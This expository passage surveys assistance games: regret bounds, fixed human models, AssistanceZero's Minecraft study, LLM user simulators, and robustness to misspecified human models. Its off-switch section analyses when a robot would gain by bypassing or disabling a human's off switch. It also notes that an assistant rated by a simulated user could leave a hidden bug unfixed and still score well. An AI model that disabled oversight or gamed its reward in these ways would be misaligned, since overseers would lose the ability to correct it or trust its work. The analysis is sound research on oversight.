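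The total regret is then at most the planner's own regret plus the regret added while the robot catches up after each change of plan. To limit this added regret, the planner uses an optimization method designed to change its answer rarely, and it reuses the same random numbers for rounding in every round. The total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound also depends on the number of actions. With four actions for each player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is larger than T until the game has lasted tens of thousands of rounds, so it gives no guarantee for shorter games.

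No person would do this unaided, because she would have to optimize over fractional menus in her head and then stick to the result while the robot visibly got things wrong. In terms of the three assumptions, she must choose without error, but she doesn't need to look beyond the current round or know what the robot is currently doing. Instead, she has to trust that the robot will learn.

### A shared code for faster learning

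If the players agree on a code beforehand, they can cut the regret to roughly T^(1/2). Halving the average shortfall then takes only four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this growth rate.

The human uses the code to tell the robot its new policy whenever the plan changes. She starts with a secret sequence of actions that both players drew at random beforehand, which alerts the robot that a message is coming. She then spells out the policy, one action at a time. In a game of a million rounds with four actions each, the alert takes 20 rounds and the policy takes 4. The alert has to be that long so that the chance of her producing it by accident while pursuing her goals is at most one in a million over the whole game.

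During those 24 rounds, her actions are unrelated to what she wants. The proof allows for up to about 55,000 changes of plan in a game of this length, and messages for all of them would take more than a million rounds. In a game of a hundred million rounds, the messages would take up about 23% of the rounds. These figures are upper limits, and the actual number of changes might be much lower. Still, the scheme suits two computer programs far better than a person and a robot. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players could reach the same rate without a shared code.

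Both rates assume that the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each goal after seeing how the players had behaved so far, regret could grow in proportion to T. The human and robot randomize separately, so the adversary can keep picking a goal on which they are badly coordinated. With two human actions and at least three goals, they can lose at least one sixth of a point per round on average compared with the best fixed pair. The proofs also don't cover the much milder way a real person's goals depend on the past, such as wanting a sandwich today after having soup yesterday.

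The robot's half of the scheme can be useful even if the human has never heard of the algorithm. If she follows any fixed rule, including a noisy one, the robot's average reward approaches what it would earn from the best fixed set of replies to her. That reward depends on her rule. If she always presses the blue button regardless of what she wants, the robot can only learn to fetch the object she most often wants.

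## Fixing a human model and planning against it

If a designer already knows the rule a human follows, the robot can plan good replies before the first move instead of finding them by trial and error. This shortcut is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, called their version a *hidden-goal MDP* because the assistant sees everything except the goal. Its definition includes the states, goals, actions and rewards, along with a human policy that gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense".

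Laidlaw and colleagues credit *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) with showing that fixing the human's policy turns any assistance game into an assistance POMDP.

### What the robot gains and what it gives up

The solver can score a robot plan with the same weighted average that Malik and colleagues use for a noisy human. Their weights change with the robot's plan, but here the weights are π_H(a_H | s, θ), which depends only on the state and the human's goal. She can be biased, careless or short-sighted, as long as π_H describes how. The solver needs to assume only that π_H predicts what she does, and no longer needs separate assumptions about how well she chooses, how far ahead she looks and what she knows about the robot.

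Holding the human's policy fixed also makes pruning safe again. Harsh replies helped in the ticket example only because they made the human more careful. In a model where she presses the wrong key 27% of the time whatever the robot does, harsh replies only reduce reward, so the solver can safely discard them.

In exchange, the modelled human no longer reacts to what the robot believes or plans. She can still react to what it has already done, since an open door or a misplaced block is part of the state, but she never accepts a worse option just so that the robot can learn from it. Fern and colleagues assume that she is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player because they wanted to model her incentive to teach. A designer could write some teaching into π_H, but the modelled human would teach in the same way whatever plan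 the solver computed.

### Suggestions that cost nothing to ignore

Planning can still be hard when the human model is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic, because the human's choices can supply the randomness. Their proof uses a game in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They expected real tasks to be easier, and looked for a class of games with better guarantees.

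In a *helper-action MDP*, the assistant makes a suggestion before each of the human's actions, for example by opening a door in front of her. She accepts it whenever it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. One simple rule is to suggest the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability. Every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the suggestion suited at least half, rejecting it rules all of those goals out. If it suited less than half, the action she takes instead suits no larger a share, and only the goals that action suits remain possible. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most seven wrong suggestions in a whole task.

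This guarantee holds only if the human never makes a mistake. If she ignores even one suggestion that fits her real goal, the assistant permanently rules that goal out. The bound is also weak when there are very many possible goals. With 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely houses, it allows about 1,300 wrong suggestions.

Fern and colleagues didn't know their users' policies in advance, so their assistant initially modeled the user as a Boltzmann-rational human working without an assistant, then corrected that model as it observed the user's actions. The initial model counted as a set number of imaginary observations. Suppose it counts as ten and gives the shortest route a probability of 70%. If the user then takes a different route ten times in a row, the estimate for the shortest route falls to 7 in 20, or 35%.

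Twelve computer science graduate students played games with the assistant. In one game, players crossed a grid to fetch something while the assistant opened doors for them. They needed 51% or 55% fewer actions than an optimal player would need alone, depending on the assistant's planning method. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54% and 64%. Some players always took the same path whatever the assistant did, and players said they liked that it tolerated their detours. A player in the door game shows her goal by walking towards it, so the assistant probably lost little by not modelling players as deliberately teaching it their goals.

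### A belief about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Fern and colleagues' planner treated each goal as a separate planning problem, which is infeasible in the Minecraft game from Laidlaw and colleagues, where the world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. The human sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. A correct placement or break adds 1 to the pair's reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the assistant was tested on ones it hadn't seen in training.

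Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns, but it hardly worked. Early in training, the assistant knows little about the house, so most of its blocks are wrong, and it learns to build almost nothing. The human's successes and mistakes also count towards the shared reward, which makes it harder to tell whether the assistant did well. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but that is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

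Their solver, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network reads the history of the game so far, h, and has four outputs, or heads:

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- the value head estimates the reward still to come;
- the goal head gives a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house;
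- the human head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The goal head avoids listing a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses by predicting each location separately, with ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. This leaves out which blocks tend to go together, but the reward for placing a block depends only on its own location, and the network makes new predictions after every move. If it gives stone a 70% chance at some location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait.

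### The search and the loss

AssistanceZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as the POMCP solver did, but the network's predictions guide each simulation:

1. At history h, the search picks the assistant action that maximizes Q(h, a_R) + c × π(a_R | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a_R)). Here Q is the average result so far, π is the policy head's probability, N counts earlier visits, and c controls how much the search explores.
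2. It draws the human's action from the human head.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. When it reaches a new history, the value head estimates the rest of the reward.

In step 2, AssistanceZero uses the fixed human model to predict the human's actions, whereas Malik and colleagues' search chose those actions to maximize reward.

During training, the program plays games with a simulated human and then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, averaged over the steps of each game:

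λ₁ KL(search ‖ policy head) + λ₂ (value head − actual return)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the λs are weights. The loss trains the policy head to match the search's choices and the value head to predict the reward that followed. The two log terms penalize poor predictions of the house and of the human's next action. The λ₄ term keeps predictions of the house close to the ones the network made while playing, because the network otherwise overfitted to the latest houses. The assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18% without that term, and to roughly zero without any memory of earlier moves.

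AssistanceZero learns to approximate the answer Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule. The predictions that minimize −log p(θ | h) over many games are the correct probabilities for each block given the history, as long as the simulated human is the one building. If real people build differently, the network makes the same kind of error as a robot that applies Bayes' rule with the wrong π_H.

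Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 games, using a simulated human that imitates real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well without search after training, when the policy head alone chose its actions. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from training, not from extra computation during play.

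### A human who considers only the state and her goal

Laidlaw and colleagues write the human's policy as π_H(a_H | s, θ) and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in the cited 2016 paper is weaker, because it lets the optimal pair of policies depend on the robot's belief as well as the state.

A small constructed game shows how much a human and a robot can lose when the human ignores the robot's belief. The human wants one of four equally likely objects. She presses a blue or a red button twice, and then the robot fetches an object. The state doesn't record her presses or count the steps. If she can take the robot's belief into account, her first press narrows the four objects to two and her second identifies the right one, so the pair always succeeds. If she considers only the state and her goal, she has to use the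 same rule for both presses, and the pair succeeds at most 62.5% of the time. Adding a step counter to the state removes this loss, and would do so in any game with a fixed opening state and no chance events.

Real players didn't fit the simplification either. An imitation model with a memory of the game predicted their moves better than one without, so Laidlaw and colleagues used the version with memory. They suggest that memory also lets one model represent players of different skill, because the early moves indicate what kind of player it is imitating. A human with a memory still fits an assistance POMDP, since the robot has seen the same moves and can use them too. But her habits must stay fixed, so the model won't predict how real players might change the way they build in response to a new assistant.

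### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight human models. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses well. One used PPO with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. They trained three more to imitate recordings of 18 games played by five people. In half of these games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for good moves but favours moves that are likely under the imitation model.

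The table compares the models with real players. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's next actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, playing alone | Cross-entropy, with an assistant | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
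| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build about three times as much as people in the first three minutes, and they predict people very poorly. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the PPO model did worse than choosing at random from 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9. The models probably predict poorly because many blocks are equally good to place next, and people choose among them by habits that the reward doesn't explain and that changing β wouldn't supply.

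Imitation, by contrast, predicts single moves well, but its small errors accumulate, and the simulated builder takes much longer than a person to finish. piKL comes close to people on both measures because a setting in its search trades one off against the other. With more weight on reward, the piKL builder finished 39% of a house in three minutes, but its predictions got worse. With more weight on imitation, it predicted people slightly better but built only 21%.

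The piKL human model plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it doesn't account for future help except through any habits it learned from the recordings.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, measured by how much of the house the pair finished and how much work the assistant saved the human. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero humans did worst. This is good evidence against training with a rational or Boltzmann-rational human here, but six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings, which favours assistants that trained with one of those six. The reward-based humans were also much faster than people, so their assistants may have had less chance to learn how to help, and the test can't separate the effect of speed from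 the effect of rationality.

### Sixteen real players

For the final test, 16 people each built a house they hadn't seen before five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant that imitated recordings of a human helper, and once with an experienced human player. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant was which. AssistanceZero had trained with the piKL human model based on all the recordings.

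Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitation assistant also helped little in simulations, where it reduced the piKL human's actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

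Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. The simulated human didn't need to teach this deliberately, since a builder who removes blocks just to fix a mistake still reveals how high the wall should be.

No participant played with an assistant trained with a rational human model. The study shows that planning against a fixed human model can produce an assistant that people find useful, but the evidence for the ranking of the human models still comes only from simulation.

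### Humans who are still learning what they want

All of these models assume that the human knows her goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption. A human repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs she doesn't know, and learns from the results. The robot tries to help but sees only her choices, not the payoffs. In simulations, a robot with the correct model of how she learns improved the results for all four of the imperfect learning rules tested. A robot that assumed she was noisily optimal could do worse than no robot, because many of her early choices are experiments and it treats them as evidence of what she prefers.

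In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers still counted this result among the paper's main contributions but worried that the setting might be too simple to be interesting.

A designer who doesn't know a user's biases can make them part of the hidden state. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant plans what advice to give while uncertain about both the user's reward and biases. With ten possible goals and five possible biases, it would have to consider fifty combinations instead of ten. The assistant may also struggle to tell some combinations apart. A cook who leaves out the salt may not want any, or she may have forgotten it. A bias that the designer left off the list will still mislead the assistant.

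### Language models as simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games could also train chatbots. Each message would be an action, and the goal would be a written description of a task that only the user can see. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a setup much like this one and measured how well the results carried over to people. They trained several copies of a small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person, and another was the same model, first trained on messages people had sent to ChatGPT.

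Then 283 people used the assistants and chose between them in pairs. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the role-player's assistant 57.3% of the time. On an automated benchmark, even the role-player's assistant had won 55.4% of its comparisons with the original, but that small gain disappeared with real people.

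Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write unusually clear messages, while real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Giving the role-player a personality and a real opening message helped, but didn't eliminate the gap on the benchmark. Using a larger model for the role-player made little difference, but when Suh and colleagues used a larger model for the user trained on real messages, its assistant's win rate against the original rose from 68% to 75%. As in Minecraft, a more capable simulated human wasn't necessarily more realistic. The benefit was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The assistants had only three billion parameters, so the effect could differ in much larger models.

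In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated user private opinions. Before each message, it writes down what it thinks of the assistant's last answer and rates that answer from 1 to 5. These simulators, also trained on real conversations, predicted people's wording far better than role-playing models of the same size. But at the largest size, they were slightly less accurate at predicting when people would complain than both the role-playing model and a simulator trained on the same conversations without the private opinions.

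The ratings can also serve as the reward for training an assistant. Naous and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using a separate judge and cut the computation by more than half. But it changes what the assistant learns to do, because the simulated user rates only what a user could realistically notice. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the human gets what she wants, even if she can't tell. If an assistant writes a program with a bug that the user won't find, hidden tests could catch the bug and lower the reward in the version that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. If the reward is the simulated user's rating, the assistant can score just as well without fixing the bug.

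## How the robot's behaviour changes when the human makes mistakes

A robot that trusts a human's signals depends on her sending the right ones. The block game can show how many mistakes she can make before the robot should stop trusting them. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human follows the pedagogic convention of placing the next block at the side for goal A and on top for goal B, but does the opposite with probability ε.

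The pragmatic robot infers goal A if she places her block at the side and goal B if she places it on top. Both goals then need a block at the side, so the robot makes the same move either way, and she alone decides which shape they build.

With the literal robot, the pair builds goal B's shape whatever she does if b, the robot's prior probability for goal A, is below 1/3. This constructed calculation gives their rewards:

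| Robot | Reward under goal A | Reward under goal B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |
| Literal, with b below 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2b |

The pragmatic robot therefore earns more only while ε is below b. With b = 0.2, the literal robot earns 1.6. The pragmatic robot earns 1.8 if she errs 10% of the time, but 1.4 if she errs 30% of the time. (When b is 1/3 or more, the literal robot also always plays the side, so the two earn the same.)

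The threshold is b because b is the chance that the literal robot's guess, goal B, is wrong. The robot should follow the human if she is wrong less often than its own guess is. A robot that knew ε would get the same rule from Bayes' theorem, since a side block makes goal A the more likely goal exactly when ε is below b.

The average reward doesn't show how widely results differ between users. At ε = 0.3, someone who wants goal A gets it 70% of the time with the pragmatic robot and never with the literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. Their claim holds here, but the extra control lowers the average reward once ε exceeds b.

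### Sixteen pairings in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested mismatches more broadly in their kitchen, with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained one robot for each of four kinds of human, who were either pedagogic or literal and either rational or noisy (Boltzmann-rational), then paired every robot with every kind of human. The table gives the proportion of games in which the pair made the right meal.

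| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |
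| Average | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.664 | |

The human's behaviour affected performance much more than the robot's model of it did. Three of the four robots had almost the same average, while the averages for the humans ranged from 0.41 to 0.94. Noise also reduced performance far less when the human was teaching. With the robot that expected a rational pedagogic human, the drop was 4 percentage points for a pedagogic human and 39 for a literal one.

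Some of this robustness may come from the Boltzmann rule, under which a person is more careful when a mistake would do more harm. A pedagogic human considers the harm of misleading the robot, so a bad signal looks worse to her than it would to a literal human.

The robot that expected a noisy literal human was the best partner for that human, but it succeeded only about 75% of the time with pedagogic humans because it gave too little weight to their clear signals. Pedagogic humans did almost perfectly with every other robot. In this test, expecting too much noise from a good teacher reduced performance about twice as much as expecting too little from a poor one.

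The literal rational human unexpectedly did slightly better with a robot that expected her to teach it (0.743) than with the robot planned for her (0.698). The second robot is supposed to play a best response to her, and no plan can beat a best response on average, so the difference must come from chance or from an imperfect plan.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the difference of 0.045 between the two averages. Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.43 to 0.50 around every average below 0.8, which is about how much single games vary when each one either succeeds or fails. The spreads therefore don't show how precise the averages are. Each average would need to come from about 800 games for the difference to be twice its standard error. The gap between pedagogic humans and noisy literal ones is large enough to detect in a few dozen games.

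In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues used ten human policies, each of which could be pedagogic or literal. The policies followed five choice rules, each with or without a bias towards waiting. The rules were perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 or β = 5, and ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.01 or ε = 0.1. The biased humans received an extra reward of 0.25 whenever they waited. This bias is a demanding test for a pedagogic convention, because waiting signalled a sandwich in their two-recipe kitchen, and a human who likes to wait could send that signal by accident.

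Pairs with an ε-greedy human also did much better when she was pedagogic, and her mistakes then did less harm. An ε-greedy human is no more careful when the stakes are high, so the extra care a Boltzmann human takes in those cases can't fully explain the pattern. But all these humans were programs that taught by following a solver's policy, so the results don't show that people who make mistakes would teach equally well.

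### What a wrong β does to the robot's belief

A robot uses β to decide how much evidence an action provides. In the game with a red and a blue button, the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A human who follows the natural convention presses the matching button with odds of e^β to 1. Each press therefore multiplies the robot's odds that the matching object is the right one by e^β̂, where β̂ is the value of β that the robot assumes.

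Suppose the true β is 1 and the robot assumes 3. The robot treats each press as 20-to-1 evidence when it is really 2.7-to-1 evidence. Starting from even odds, it is 95% sure of her goal after one press, although she presses the right button only 73% of the time.

With even odds, the overconfident robot still fetches the same object as one with the right β. A strong prior changes that. Say the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants blue, and she keeps to her convention however the robot responds. A red press raises the probability of red to 83% if β̂ = 3, but only to 40% if β̂ = 1. So the first robot follows every press, while the second always fetches blue. The success rates are:

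| True β | Robot assumes β̂ = 3 | Robot assumes β̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |

The robot starts following her at β̂ = 1.4, where the error rate it assumes for her falls below 20%, the chance that its prior guess is wrong. The rule is the same as in the block game, except that here the robot applies it to the assumed error rate.

More presses reduce the problem. If she presses repeatedly for the same object, either robot will eventually settle on the button she has pressed more often, and β̂ affects only how fast it becomes confident. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general version of this. A robot that watches a Boltzmann-rational human for long enough can still infer a reward function that ranks every policy correctly, even if it assumes the wrong β. Assuming twice the true β halves all the inferred rewards,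 which leaves the ranking unchanged.

They also prove that if the whole ranking has to be right, the only error about her behaviour that the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. If the robot needs only the best policy, the model tolerates any human who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors about her behaviour.

This is reassuring if the robot studies recordings, but less so if it has to help after a single move. The proof also covers a human acting alone, and it allows the robot to rescale the entire reward, but the scale matters if the designer has already fixed part of the reward. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, which at β = 1 means tea is worth 1 more to her. A robot that assumes β = 3 infers a difference of only 1/3. If it knows that fetching tea reduces the reward by 0.5, it wrongly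 concludes that the trip isn't worthwhile.

### How much harm a small modelling error can do

A model of the human can be wrong about many things besides β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measured model error by the KL divergence between the real and predicted action probabilities, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

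One discouraging result holds for any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations. There is always a possible human whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but whose demonstrations lead the robot to infer a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error. This happens even though the demonstrations contain her most likely actions.

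Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and the robot sees one choice. She behaves as the robot's model predicts, except that under one extreme goal she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around the one the robot saw. The window can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. The observation is overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal, but the robot can't recognise this because its model leaves out her quirk. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, because her quirk has to coincide exactly with the robot's data.

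They then prove a more useful bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The bound requires the real and assumed policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. When this condition holds, halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so a designer can't assume it holds.

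Another test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the robot has to infer where the pad is. Ten people played, and they often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were experts could mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the robot human models that mixed expert play with the imitation in different proportions. The robot's error shrank as the share of imitation grew.

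This is encouraging, but every step in that series moved the model directly towards the policy that produced the data, so the result may not hold for a designer who corrects one bias but misses another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dispute the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can have almost identical parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also point out that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues' bound assumes a single best fit. Skalse and Abate's measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour deviates even slightly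 from the model.

Near-ties help explain this result. If a person with β = 1 values tea at 0.01 more than coffee, she chooses it 50.25% of the time. If the robot's estimate of that figure is half a percentage point too low, it infers that she prefers coffee. Its ranking is completely wrong, but she loses only 0.01 per cup. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that typical losses are large. Both of Skalse and Abate's papers also find that the robot's inference can tolerate a wrong β but not a wrong discount rate, which matters for short-sighted humans.

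*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated humans with various irrationalities and compared a robot that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann human with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed the robot's inference much more than the irrationalities themselves did.

### Whether to let a fallible human switch the robot off

A robot that helps a human may have to decide whether to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch. Switching off is worth 0 to her, and the action is worth U, which she knows but the robot doesn't.

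The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. A rational human allows useful actions and stops harmful ones, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either useful or harmful. But if the robot is certain of U, her choice can't tell it anything, and any chance that she will choose wrongly is a reason to bypass her.

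In a constructed example, the action is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once earns 0.8 on average. If the human errs with probability ε, waiting earns

0.6 × 2 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 1 × ε = 1.2 − 1.6ε

Waiting is better only if ε is below 0.25. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
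|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

If the stakes were equal, with values of 1 and −1, the threshold would be the probability that the action is bad. The robot would then defer whenever the human is wrong less often than its own guess would be, as in the block game.

A Boltzmann-rational human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. In the original example, with values of 2 and −1, the robot does better by waiting if β is above about 0.64. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so that 0 means a rational human.) At this threshold, she wrongly stops the good action 22% of the time and fails to stop the bad one 35% of the time. The robot can therefore benefit from waiting for someone who often allows a mildly harmful action, as long as she rarely blocks a very useful one.

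For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′ is how steeply her approval rises with the action's value, U, and an override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her choices depending on U. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears if her decisions don't depend on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random, regardless of U.

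One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. A big red off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the child's judgement is poor. The same reasoning is worrying if the car is wrong about its task or underestimates its passenger's judgement.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human and robot did best together when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but also worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when more actions were available.

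The robot can lose value by either underestimating or overestimating the human's error rate, ε. In the example with values of 2 and −1, suppose the robot believes ε is 0.1 but it is really 0.4. The robot waits and earns 0.56 instead of 0.8. If it believes ε is 0.4 but it is really 0.1, it acts and earns 0.8 instead of 1.04. The loss is 0.24 either way, but the second mistake is harder to discover because a robot that acts without waiting for her never sees the decisions that would have shown how reliable she is.

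*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational. The paper assumes that an irrational human always picks the worse option, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human compares options with some random noise, so she errs mostly when two options are close in value. She first tells the robot about some of her preferences, and the robot learns from these before deciding whether to defer. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to such a human. If asking lowers the payoff, such a robot acts without asking even a perfectly rational human.

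In each of 1,000 simulations, robots learned a human's preferences from 30 of her noisy comparisons. One robot kept only its best estimate of her preferences, as a standard neural network would, and never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty in different ways, and all sometimes deferred. The robots knew exactly how noisy her comparisons were, so the simulations don't test what happens when a robot gets the noise level wrong.

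### Estimating β from surprising actions

The main remedy is for the robot to estimate β while inferring the human's goal. If it sees an action that none of the goals explains, it should suspect that its model fits her poorly and draw weaker conclusions from what she does next. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this effect, citing 2018 work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues. After such an action, a robot would typically lose "situational confidence" and choose not to act.

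In a game constructed for illustration, the human wants either a blue or a red object, with equal probability, and can press a blue, red or green button. The green button serves neither goal. The robot assigns equal probability to the human being reliable (β = 3) and to her pressing at random (β = 0). A reliable human presses the correct button 91% of the time and each of the others 4.5%.

If she presses green, the probability that she is pressing at random rises from 50% to 88%. The robot has learned nothing about which object she wants, but it will now give less weight to her next press:

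| What the robot has seen | Probability of blue, with β fixed at 3 | Probability of blue, with β estimated |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 95% | 77% |
| green, then blue | 95% | 57% |

Suppose fetching the right object is worth 1, fetching the wrong one is worth −2 and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot should fetch an object only if it is more than two-thirds sure that it is the right one. After a single blue press, both the robot with a fixed β and the one that estimates β fetch the blue object. If the human pressed green first, the robot with a fixed β still fetches the blue object, but the one that estimates β waits.

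This works well when odd actions are slips. But a low estimate of β can also mean that her goal is missing from the robot's list. If she wants a green object and presses green three times, the robot becomes more than 99% sure that she is pressing at random, although she has been consistent. Doing nothing may be safer than fetching the wrong object, but she can't get what she wants until someone adds the missing goal.

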